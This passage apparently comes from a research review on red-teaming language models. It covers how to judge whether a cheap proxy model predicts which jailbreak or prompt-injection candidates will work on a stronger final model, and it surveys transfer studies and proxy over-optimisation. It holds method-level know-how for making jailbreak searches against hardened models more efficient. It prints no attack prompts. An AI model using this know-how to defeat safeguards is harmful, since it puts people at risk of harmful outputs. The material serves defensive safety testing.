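In the table below, a "hit" is a candidate whose final score meets a chosen threshold, such as misbehaviour in at least half of the samples. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

| Statistic | What it measures | Value for a useless proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line | 0 |
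| Spearman correlation | The same, after replacing each score with its rank | 0 |
| Kendall correlation | The share of candidate pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders | 0 |
| AUROC | The chance that a random hit has a higher proxy score than a random miss | 0.5 |
| Top-k recall | The share of the final model's k best candidates that the proxy keeps | The share of all candidates that the proxy keeps |

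Suppose three candidates make the proxy misbehave 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, and the final model 0%, 1% and 20% of the time. Both rank correlations are 1, because the order is the same. The Pearson correlation is 0.89, because the final model's rate rises by 1 point and then by 19, while the proxy's rises by 40 each time. A search that keeps the highest scorers would keep the same candidates with either set of scores, so the Pearson correlation matters little there. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward affects how much the proposer's weights change, and when using the proxy's failure rate to predict the final model's.

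Even a rank correlation measures the order of all the candidates, while a search only needs the proxy to find the best ones. A proxy could separate bad candidates from mediocre ones perfectly, rank the best ones at random and still have a high Spearman correlation. Top-k recall comes closest to measuring what a search needs. If the proxy's top 40 of 200 candidates include 14 of the 20 that score highest on the final model, recall is 70%, while a random 40 would include four of them on average.

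Drug discovery has the same problem, because a laboratory can test only a few of the molecules that a computer ranks. *Machine‐learning scoring functions to improve structure‐based binding affinity prediction and virtual screening* recommends measuring the share of active molecules at the very top of the list. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* calls complaints about AUROC "misinformed", because AUROC uses all the data and is therefore statistically steadier. It also accepts that a single AUROC can mislead about the top of the list, and that AUROC's advantage appears when averaging over many tests. A red-teamer usually has one pilot, so top-k recall seems the better main measure, though it is noisy. With only 20 top candidates, the 70% in the example has a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. A tester should therefore report a rank correlation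 or AUROC alongside top-k recall.

It also helps to measure how much performance is lost when the proxy chooses wrongly. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation* (2025) uses small models to choose training data for large ones, and reports the rank correlation and the performance lost by trusting the small models' top choices. Training the small models with a much lower learning rate raised the rank correlation from under 0.75 to over 0.92 and reduced the lost performance. A red-teamer could similarly use a pilot to adjust the proxy's system prompt or temperature, as long as they confirm the improvement on a fresh set of candidates.

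A pilot should also record how widely the proxy scores vary. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning progressed faster when the reward model's initial scores for responses varied more. The search will still be slow if the proxy ranks candidates correctly but gives nearly all of them the same score.

### Ranking models and ranking candidates

Some of the strongest correlations in this field are for a different task, ranking models by how easily they break. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a quick check can predict how a model will hold up under a thorough attack, using 33 open models and 300 harmful requests. The thorough attack combined six published methods to produce 727 versions of each request, or over 7 million attempts across all the models. It counted as successful on a request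 if at least one version drew a response that two safety classifiers both marked as harmful.

The simplest quick check was *direct prompting*, which sends the plain request and takes one response. Its success rate was generally below 5%, except on very weak models that the thorough attack broke almost every time. The relationship between the two methods' success rates was therefore far from linear, and the Pearson correlation was low. But across model families the Spearman correlation was 0.94 and the Kendall correlation 0.83, which means direct prompting ranked about 91% of model pairs in the same order as the thorough attack. Two more forceful quick checks had Spearman correlations of 0.79 and 0.90.

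Direct prompting took about one second per request on a single graphics processor, against 1,731 seconds for the thorough attack. For all 300 requests, that is five minutes per model instead of six days. Direct prompting needed at least 50 requests to rank models better than the other checks did. With fewer, a robust model's measured failure rate is often zero. A model that fails on 2% of requests has a 36% chance of showing no failures in 50 requests, but almost no chance of showing none in 300. Beyer and colleagues expect the number of requests needed to grow as models become more robust.

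The proxy in this study is a cheaper test of the same model, not a weaker model standing in for a stronger one. Each model contributes one overall rate per test, so the 0.94 correlation shows that direct prompting can identify the more robust of two models. It doesn't show which of the 727 versions will work on a particular model, which a search has to find out. The models were also all small (under 10 billion parameters, according to Beyer and colleagues), and they ranged from nearly defenceless to specially hardened. A wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach, as *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out about comparisons of search engines. The method could still help earlier, as a quick way to find a proxy model about as robust as the final one.

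Ranking models is easier partly because errors on single items can average out. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses that people had already voted on. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed only weakly with the votes on individual pairs (0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each pair had only one voter. The same judge still ranked the nine chatbots almost as the voters did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89. Averaging doesn't always work, though. The worst judge's ranking had a correlation of only 0.17. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, compared 48 judges and found that those better at scoring single responses were not always better at ranking models. A judge's success at ranking models is therefore weak evidence that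 it can rank candidates in a search.

Chang and colleagues give the clearest evidence that how often a model breaks and which prompts break it are separate matters. They started from language models of 1 billion parameters and gave them all the same safety training. They then drew 20 responses from each model to 3,212 adversarial prompts and correlated the failure rates, prompt by prompt, between pairs of models:

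| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Same best attack template |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Training data, but not the run | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Neither | 0.779 | not given |

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the training data accounted for about half of the variation in how often a model broke, but had little effect on which prompts broke it. That depended mostly on the individual pretraining run, even when the data was the same. A smaller relative of the final model normally comes from a separate pretraining run, so it may have less in common with the final model than you would expect from the family name. A weakened copy starts from the final model's weights, so its ranking of candidates should be closer to the final model's. This is an extrapolation, because the closest pairs in the experiments differed only in the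 order of their safety-training examples, while weakening a model changes much more. The models were also tiny by current standards.

The table also shows that the proxy's top candidate can be the wrong choice even when the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.81, the attack template that worked best on one model, out of 91, was usually not the best on the other. A shortlist transferred much more reliably. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on another model trained on the same data. The prompts broke the second model 93% as often as the first. To keep luck from inflating the first model's failure rate, they chose the prompts using half of its samples and measured the rate on the other half. A pilot can use the same split to measure how well the final model's own best candidates really do.

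Models agree less when failures are rare. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that 509 of 6,000 prompts made at least one of seven models fail, but only 18 made all seven fail. Another 43 made all three Gemma models fail but no model from any other family.

A small model can nevertheless help choose which items to test on a large one. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used a 7-billion-parameter model to decide which test items to label when measuring the errors of a 70-billion-parameter model. This typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with choosing items at random. The large model still answered the chosen items, and a weighting formula corrected for the uneven selection, so poor choices by the small model made the estimate noisier without biasing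 it. The tasks were ordinary text classification, which is much easier to predict than misbehaviour.

### Correcting for sampling noise

Even a perfect proxy would not reach a correlation of 1 in a pilot, because ten samples measure each candidate's score imprecisely. Psychologists have had a correction for this since 1904, when Charles Spearman worked out how measurement error weakens correlations. As *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula,

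observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between candidates. To estimate it, the tester splits each candidate's samples into two halves and correlates the average scores of the halves. If this correlation is h, the reliability of scores averaged over all the samples is 2h/(1 + h). A correlation of 0.43 therefore implies a reliability of 0.60, and a correlation of 0.67 implies 0.80.

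Suppose the pilot shows a correlation of 0.50, with reliabilities of 0.6 for the final model and 0.8 for the proxy. The underlying correlation, which the two models would show with unlimited samples, is 0.50/√(0.6 × 0.8), or 0.72. This is the right number for judging whether the models behave alike.

The correlation corrected for noise in both scores is too optimistic as a forecast for the search, because the search has to use noisy proxy scores. Correcting only for the final model's noise, with a reliability of 0.6, gives 0.50/√0.6, or 0.65, as the estimated correlation between a ten-sample proxy score and the true final score. If the search takes only five samples per candidate, the proxy's reliability falls to 0.67 and the correlation to 0.59. If the pilot correlation is low, it may therefore be better to take more proxy samples, which are cheap, before changing the proxy.

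*Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a formula for the standard error of the corrected value. With 150 candidates and roughly normal scores, the standard error of the 0.72 is about 0.10, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.91. Once reliability is above 0.8, more samples per candidate add little, and the money is better spent on more candidates.

### Agreement among the best candidates

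A proxy that works well over all the candidates will look much worse over the best ones. If both sets of scores are jointly normal (they follow bell curves and have a linear relationship), the correlation within a group selected by proxy score is

r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²),

where r is the correlation over all candidates and u is the standard deviation of the proxy scores in the selected group divided by their standard deviation overall. In the top tenth of a normal distribution, u is about 0.41. A correlation of 0.70 over all candidates therefore falls to about 0.37 within the proxy's top tenth.

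The same proxy correlates less strongly with the final score among the selected candidates because their proxy scores are similar. The remaining differences in their final scores come mostly from things the proxy doesn't capture. Researchers who study entrance examinations call this *range restriction*. They face it because they see later results only for the applicants who were admitted. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it orders the people it has already selected. A red team makes the same mistake if it runs only its shortlist on the final model, finds a correlation of 0.37 and discards the proxy.

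A proxy with a correlation of 0.70 can produce a useful shortlist, but the final model still has to rank the candidates on it. Under the same assumption, the proxy's top tenth contains just under half of the final model's top tenth, and its top fifth contains about 70% of them. Random selections of the same sizes would contain 10% and 20%. A longer shortlist is often worth the extra evaluations by the final model.

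### Scores that bunch at one end

Real scores are rarely normally distributed. Most candidates score zero on a cautious final model, which is a *floor effect*, and most score near the maximum on a proxy that complies with nearly everything, which is a *ceiling effect*. Either effect hides differences between candidates, and a floor effect in the final model makes its reward sparse.

Percentage agreement is especially misleading here. If the final model refuses 95% of the candidates, a proxy that refuses everything agrees with it 95% of the time but is useless for a search. Similarly, in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), experts gave 86% of 1,600 summaries full marks for fluency, so a judge that always gave full marks would have agreed with them 86% of the time. The study's two language-model judges matched the experts on only 13% and 25% of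 summaries, but their unrounded scores had Kendall correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 with the experts' ratings, so they contained some information about the order of the summaries, unlike constant full marks.

The judge can also cause scores to bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on pairs of responses and found that the better response often scored above 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly lower, with many ties. The ratings also changed between runs. Averaging several ratings, or using a rubric with more distinct levels, gives the pilot more distinct scores to compare.

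When the final model's scores show a floor effect, testers usually add candidates that have worked on earlier models. This widens the range of scores, which raises the correlation, so the tester should report results with and without the added candidates. If the final model still almost never fails, the tester can't tell from the pilot whether the proxy ranks candidates correctly, however much the proxy scores vary.

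### Why the pilot can be too optimistic

The correlation measured in the pilot can overstate how well the proxy will predict the final score later in the search. A varied first batch contains many easy cases, such as blunt requests that both models refuse, and these raise the correlation. The search soon drops these cases and moves towards candidates unlike any in the pilot. It also tends to select candidates that the proxy overrates, so agreement can fall further as selection continues.

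Research on reward models shows why a check on fixed data isn't enough. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* describes reward models that were accurate on a standard set of responses but inaccurate on responses from the model being trained. They guided training poorly, and the model tended to exploit them. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that reward models with similar test accuracy led to quite different results after optimisation. Accuracy predicted the results better when the method only picked the best of several responses than when it used reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a public benchmark was negatively correlated with how much the trained model improved. A proxy model in a red-teaming search has the same role as a reward model, so a good pilot result probably deserves more trust if the search will only filter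 candidates than if it will train a proposer for thousands of steps.

A tester can extend the pilot with a short trial search, then score 50 or so of its later candidates on both models. These candidates' proxy scores cover a narrower range, which can lower the correlation, so a more useful check is whether the final scores rose as much as the pilot predicts. With a correlation of 0.70 and a roughly linear relationship, if the average proxy score rises by two standard deviations, the average final score should rise by about 1.4. If it rises much less than that, the agreement found in the pilot doesn't hold for the search's candidates.

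## How well scores have carried over to stronger models

*Transfer* is the extent to which candidates found on one model also work on another. Studies of many pairs of models have measured transfer rates from 0% to about 90%. Few of these studies report the rank correlations that a pilot would give. Most take the candidates that did best on one model, try them on another and count the successes, as a red team does with its shortlist. The resulting rate depends both on how well the first model picked the candidates and on how easy the second model is to break, and these two effects are often hard to separate.

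### One proxy and six closed models

The research lab Transluce published one of the most informative tests in September 2025. It used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from July 2024, to write prompts that draw harmful responses from other models. One of the two kinds of reward it used was the sampled judge score, which works with any model but gives almost no signal on a very cautious one.

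The other was the *propensity bound*, which estimates how likely a model is to misbehave even when none of its sampled responses shows it. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to candidate x, and J(x, y) for the probability that the judge counts y as misbehaviour. The final score R(x) is the sum of p(y | x) × J(x, y) over every possible response. Nobody can add up every response, and samples from a cautious model rarely include the harmful ones. The bound therefore uses responses from another source, q, that produces the behaviour often. In its basic form,

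log R(x) ≥ E[log p(y | x) + log J(x, y) − log q(y | x)], where y is a random response from q.

The right-hand side never exceeds the true value, and it equals the true value if q produces harmful responses in the same proportions as the model would. Suppose a model misbehaves once in a million responses to one candidate and once in 10,000 responses to another. Five samples for each candidate will almost certainly include no misbehavior. With a well-chosen q, the bound comes close to −13.8 for the first candidate and −9.2 for the second, so the proposer can learn which is better.

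Users of a closed model normally can't get p(y | x) for a response they supply themselves. Transluce computed the bound on GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and optimised the prompts on that model alone. The prompts then had these success rates:

| Model | Released | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b (the proxy) | August 2025 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 88% |
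| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 18% |
| GPT-5-thinking | August 2025 | 6% |
| GPT-5-main | August 2025 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0% |

Almost nothing transferred from GPT-oss-20b to GPT-5, although OpenAI released both in the same month. Nearly everything transferred to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a shared developer neither guaranteed transfer nor was required for it. The likelier explanation is that GPT-5 and the Claude models were much more robust than the proxy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 were not.

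The high rates are only weak evidence that the proxy ranks candidates well, because of the ceiling effect. The study's summary lists 26% for Claude Sonnet 4 alongside 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88% for GPT-4.1, but the 26% comes from a different training run. Sonnet 4's rate was 18% in the run that produced the other two figures.

Transluce also tried adding stronger models to the reward, with a weight of 0.2. Success rose from 2% to 78% on GPT-5-main and from 18% to 92% on Claude Sonnet 4. So these models had many failures of the kind Transluce was looking for, and the search on GPT-oss-20b alone had missed them. The higher rates don't measure transfer from the proxy, because the proposer was also learning from stronger models. A response from a stronger model costs the same whatever weight its score is given.

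### Models that represent text similarly

A team would like to know before the search which proxy will transfer. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested two possible predictors, a prompt's strength on the source model and the similarity between the source and target models. The study used 20 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, all from 2024 and ranging from half a billion to 70 billion parameters, giving 380 ordered source-target pairs.

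The prompts came from a public benchmark that presents 313 harmful requests in 33 ways, for a total of 10,329 prompts. Each model responded ten times to each prompt, and a judge scored every response from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength was its average score on the source model. A prompt succeeded on the target model if at least one of the target's ten responses scored 0.5 or higher.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues:

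1. gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded their activations at the end of each prompt, about 80% of the way through the layers;
2. found, separately in each model, the 100 other prompts whose activations were closest to each prompt's;
3. divided the number of neighbour pairs that appeared in both models by the number that appeared in at least one.

If two models share 60 of the 100 neighbours for a typical prompt, their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Two models that placed the prompts at random would score about 0.005. Real pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5.

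For each pair, Angell and colleagues then used AUROC to measure how well strength on the source predicted success on the target. Strength was a good predictor for every highly similar pair, but for less similar pairs it was sometimes good and sometimes poor. High similarity is therefore a reason to trust a proxy, though a less similar model may also predict well.

The relationship looked much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives just 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama 70B, so it is too early to rely on this finding. The AUROC was also averaged over both directions of transfer, so it doesn't show whether transfer from a weak model to a strong one differs from the reverse.

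Angell and colleagues also tried to make models more similar. In three pairs, they trained one model to imitate the responses of a model from another family to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the first model's own refusals so that it stayed cautious. The largest rise in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. Prompts that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated, in all three pairs and at every threshold for strength. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. But the gains in transfer didn't closely follow the gains in similarity during training, so the similarity measure probably captures only part of what affects transfer. Imitation within a family hardly changed similarity.

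This similarity is hard to use when choosing a proxy for a closed model, because measuring it requires activations from both models. A cruder method is to choose a proxy from the same developer. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) paired closed models that read images with open proxies, from the same developer where possible. Candidates transferred better with these pairings than with random ones. So a shared developer can help on average, even though it didn't help with GPT-oss-20b and GPT-5.

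### From robust models to weaker ones

Transfer also depends on direction. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models from 2023 and 2024. These suffixes are short strings of apparent nonsense that an optimiser adds to a harmful request. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B, the hardest of the four to break, worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. Llama was the smaller of the two, which suggests that robustness mattered more than size.

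*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for whole conversations. Candidates from stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but success on weaker models did not necessarily carry over to the largest ones. It therefore recommends using larger open models as proxies.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a proposer that specialises in *prompt injection*, planting text in an email, web page or file to hijack the AI agent that reads it. OpenAI trained the proposer against a population of its own models up to GPT-5.5. When OpenAI replayed the attacks on versions the proposer had not trained against, up to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, they worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

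Attacks are harder to carry over to newer models. GPT-5.6, from mid-2026, was trained on attacks by GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues tested it on attacks that people had written for a competition in late 2025. One appeared to work, but a check by hand showed that it had not. The model was less secure against GPT-Red attacks that the team had held back from training because the attacks were especially strong or unfamiliar. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these, depending on the set. Old candidates can therefore still expose weaknesses in a new model, but a library of attacks that its developer already knows may expose none.

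Even models from the same period differ in their weaknesses. In an early run, Wallace and colleagues trained the proposer against nine fixed models, and many of the attacks that succeeded on one model did not transfer well to the other eight. This was partly by design, because the training rewarded the proposer for adapting to each model. In preliminary experiments, a proposer trained against only one model often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

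Current models can differ so much that the proxy's scores are useless for finding the same failures on the final model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested the safeguards of leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). In June and July 2026 they tried 1,500 fixed candidates, 1,000 that combined known techniques at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. They counted a candidate as *universal* if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

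| Model | Universal candidates among 1,000 random ones | Universal candidates among 500 by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous versions, also had none. A red team that used Grok 4.5 as its proxy for Claude Fable 5 would have found hundreds of apparently excellent candidates, none of which would have met the same standard on the final model. Some may still have worked on a few requests without reaching the 75% threshold. The automatic judges also missed 24% of the true successes in a human-checked sample, so the counts are more likely too low than too high. Neither point makes Grok a good proxy for Claude. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out searches that adapt to the model's responses, and such a search might well have found something.

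### From large models down to small ones

If prompts that jailbreak large models usually jailbreak small ones too, developers could use a small model to detect them early. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built a filter based on this idea in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. A small *draft model* responds to the user's prompt first, and a safety classifier checks the drafts. The large model receives the prompt only if the classifier labels the drafts safe.

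Cai and colleagues generated 30,000 prompts aimed at three large models from 2024 (Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B and Phi-3 Medium), then tried them on six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. For prompts from a method that uses the large model's gradients, the transfer rate reached 0.88 on the best pair of models. For prompts from an evolutionary method, the highest rate was 0.53, and most pairs were below 0.2.

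These rates count the prompts that worked on both models as a share of all the prompts, including those that had failed on the large model. A low rate can therefore result from prompts failing on either model. Cai and colleagues also found that taking up to 35 responses per prompt from the small model hardly raised the rate. Because the rate is an average over responses, extra samples should make it steadier but not higher. The finding is no reason to avoid taking more proxy samples when ranking candidates.

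With 20 drafts per prompt, the filter classified 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as a filter that reads only the prompt. With the better of the two draft models, it reduced missed attacks by an average of 57% for the gradient-based method but only 8% for the evolutionary one.

Transfer from a large model to a small one shows that the small model shares many of the large model's failures, so it would miss few of them. But a shortlist depends on how many of the small model's failures the large model shares, which this transfer doesn't show. The draft models separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones, such as requests for a recipe. A red-teaming search has a harder task, because nearly all its candidates are harmful prompts and it has to rank them against each other.

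### Has transfer to closed models become weaker?

In a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave discusses nonsense strings that an attacker optimises using an open model's internals. He says that transfer from open models now works "a bit less well perhaps", because companies' training methods increasingly differ and a good proxy is harder to find. The show notes drop his hedge and state that transfer "has degraded". Gleave tests these models for a living, but he is giving a cautious opinion and offers no measurements.

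The published numbers fit the claim, at least for optimised strings. Cai and colleagues recount that in 2023, strings optimised on two open models worked more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and the first Claude. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used a newer method to optimise a string on Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023. The string's success rate was 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low on GPT-4 Turbo and on two versions of Gemini Flash from 2024.

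Images have transferred even less. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) optimised images on a 7-billion-parameter model and tested them on two closed models from 2025. On GPT-5, harmful requests succeeded 26% of the time with the image and 24% without it. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded less often with the image (20%) than without it (30%). The study attributes the poor transfer to the difference in size between the proxy and the final models, but did not test a larger proxy because of limited compute.

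Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, used Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model from September 2024, to optimise candidates in two ways. One search looked for candidates that scored high and kept scoring high after small changes. The other looked for *sensitive* candidates, for which small changes made a large difference. Wu and colleagues tried both kinds on other models:

| Model | Released | Stable candidates | Sensitive candidates |
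|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 16.1% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 23.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 28.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 31.5% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 34.1% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2026 | 52.7% | 68.5% |

The closed models were harder to break than the open ones. Wu and colleagues list several possible reasons, including size, safety training and filters around the model, and say their experiments can't separate them. The newest model in the table was the easiest to break, so age doesn't fully explain the results. Model family doesn't either, since Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in the table most closely related to the proxy, was about as hard to break as Llama.

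Transluce's prompts worked 88% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 89% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Wu and colleagues' candidates worked between 23% and 44% of the time on the same two models. The studies used different requests and judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that weak transfer to a closed model can be due to the search as much as to the model. *ContextualJailbreak* also reports high success rates on closed models for conversations developed on a single open model from another family.

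Gleave is probably right about nonsense strings. For candidates in ordinary language, the gap between closed models that are hard to break and those that aren't seems to be widening. For example, Hu and colleagues' shortlist did far better on GPT-4o than on GPT-5. It is still unknown whether diverging training methods contribute to this, because nobody has compared equally robust closed models that differ in their similarity to the proxy.

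### When a proxy has predicted well

Of the conditions in these studies, the difference in robustness between the proxy and the final model seems to matter most. Proxies have predicted well when the final model was about as easy to break as they were, or easier, and badly when it was much harder to break. Similarity between the two models can help a team choose between equally robust proxies, but it doesn't help if the final model resists every attack found with the proxy.

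Transfer also depends on the behaviour a prompt targets. In Cai and colleagues' tests, prompts about hacking, violence, theft and misinformation often transferred at rates above 0.6, while those about cyberbullying, illegal drugs and fraud generally had lower rates. This pattern varied with the models. Prompts about violence aimed at Llama 3 70B transferred to two of the small models at rates of 0.7 to 0.9, but those aimed at Qwen 1.5 72B often transferred to the same two at rates below 0.2.

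Timm and colleagues found a similar split between Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's candidates were universal for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal candidates as Grok 4.3, or more. A team using Grok 4.3 as a proxy for Grok 4.5 would have done well in cybersecurity but found nothing that carried over in biology, so it makes sense to run the pilot separately for each behaviour.

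Nearly all this evidence concerns harmful requests and attacks on AI agents. Jao and Lampinen's probe, which carried over from one Gemma model to others, is a rare test on a wider range of behaviour. Developers work hard to remove known ways of getting harmful help from their newest models, which lowers transfer to those models. Flattery or deception might transfer more reliably if developers have given it less of this attention, but this would need to be measured.

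Transfer also depends on the type of candidate, and the type that scores higher on the proxy can transfer worse. In Wu and colleagues' study, stable candidates succeeded more often than sensitive ones on the proxy (64.5% against 58.0% on the study's own requests), but the sensitive candidates transferred better to every other model. Wu and colleagues also optimised sensitive candidates directly on six small open models, and on all six the transferred candidates had higher success rates than the direct ones. This is surprising enough to suggest that the two rates may count different sets of prompts, so it is safer to compare stable and sensitive candidates within the transfer results.

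A candidate may exploit a weakness that many models share, or it may fit one model closely. Ball and colleagues could see part of this difference in a model's activations. The suffixes that transferred best pushed the activations strongly away from a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and a new request was much less useful, explaining at most 5% of the variation in success within each model. Accounting for the specific request and suffix as well raised this to between 61% and 79%, since some requests were easy to break with almost any suffix and some suffixes worked on almost any request.

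A tester can look for such broad candidates without seeing activations by checking whether each candidate works on several requests and several proxies. Timm and colleagues' expert used judgement to do something similar, choosing techniques that had worked across many earlier tests. The expert's universal candidates covered three or more fields far more often than the random ones did. But this breadth produced no universal candidate on Claude or GPT, so breadth can help a tester choose between candidates on a suitable proxy but can't make up for an unsuitable one.

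## What happens when the search exploits the proxy's errors

Every proxy overrates some candidates, and a search that keeps the candidates with the highest proxy scores tends to select the overrated ones. At first this only makes the results look better than they are. With enough selection, the proxy score can keep rising while the final score levels off or falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

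### The expected score of the best candidate

Suppose a search draws N random candidates and picks the one with the highest proxy score. Measure both scores in standard deviations from their averages, and write P for the proxy score, F for the final score and r for their correlation. If the two are jointly normal, then

F = rP + √(1 − r²) × e,

where e is the part of the final score that the proxy score can't predict. It averages 0 and is independent of P, so picking the highest P has no effect on it. This leaves

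expected F of the chosen candidate = r × expected P of the chosen candidate.

The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and larger pools reach further. With r = 0.7, the formula gives:

| Candidates (N) | Expected proxy score of the best | Its expected final score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
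| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |

For example, candidates might make the final model misbehave 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Someone who trusted the proxy score would expect a 52% misbehavior rate from the best of 1,000 candidates, but the actual rate would be about 43%.

Under these assumptions, a larger search still finds better candidates, because the final score rises 0.7 times as much as the proxy score. But picking a single winner by proxy score wastes much of the effort, since choosing from about 53 candidates by exact final score would do as well as choosing from 1,000 by proxy score. Testing a shortlist on the final model recovers part of the loss.

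In *The Optimizer's Curse*, a decision analysis paper, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. The effect shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, and this result still held when Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's simulated figures.

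Their Bayesian remedy pulls each estimate towards the overall average, and pulls noisy estimates further. This lowers the high scores, but can change the candidates' order only if they have different numbers of samples. Suppose one candidate worked in two of two samples and another in 17 of 20. If the prior is an average rate of 20% with the weight of five samples, the first estimate falls from 100% to 43% and the second from 85% to 72%.

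Taking more proxy samples per candidate also reduces the disappointment, but only the part that comes from sampling luck. The rest comes from real differences between the proxy and the final model, which more samples don't change.

### Why an adaptive search can do worse

The calculation above applies to a fixed pool of random candidates, but an adaptive search changes the pool by making new candidates from the winners. The proposer can raise the proxy score by exploiting a weakness that both models share or one that only the proxy has. When a developer fixes a shared weakness in the final model, only the proxy still has it, so a search against a cautious final model can find many proxy-only weaknesses. Later rounds make new candidates from the ones that exploit these weaknesses, which is one reason a pilot's results can be too optimistic.

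Even in a fixed pool, the gains can stop or reverse if the proxy's errors aren't normal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse how well a reward model picks the best of N responses, and the same mathematics applies to picking candidates. Let Q(u) be the average final score of candidates at quantile u of the proxy score, so that Q(0.99) is the average at the 99th percentile. The winner's expected final score is

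V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) shifts towards the top of the ranking. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% nearly half the time. A larger N can therefore lower the final score only if Q decreases over some part of the ranking. If Q decreases only at the very top, the effect isn't visible until N is large enough for winners to come from there often.

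Gui and colleagues worked out what happens for several kinds of error:

| Error in the proxy score | Final score of the winner as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace, with more large errors than the normal | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed, with occasional huge errors | Rises, then falls back to that of a random pick |
| Normal, but largest for candidates with low final scores | Can fall below that of a random pick |

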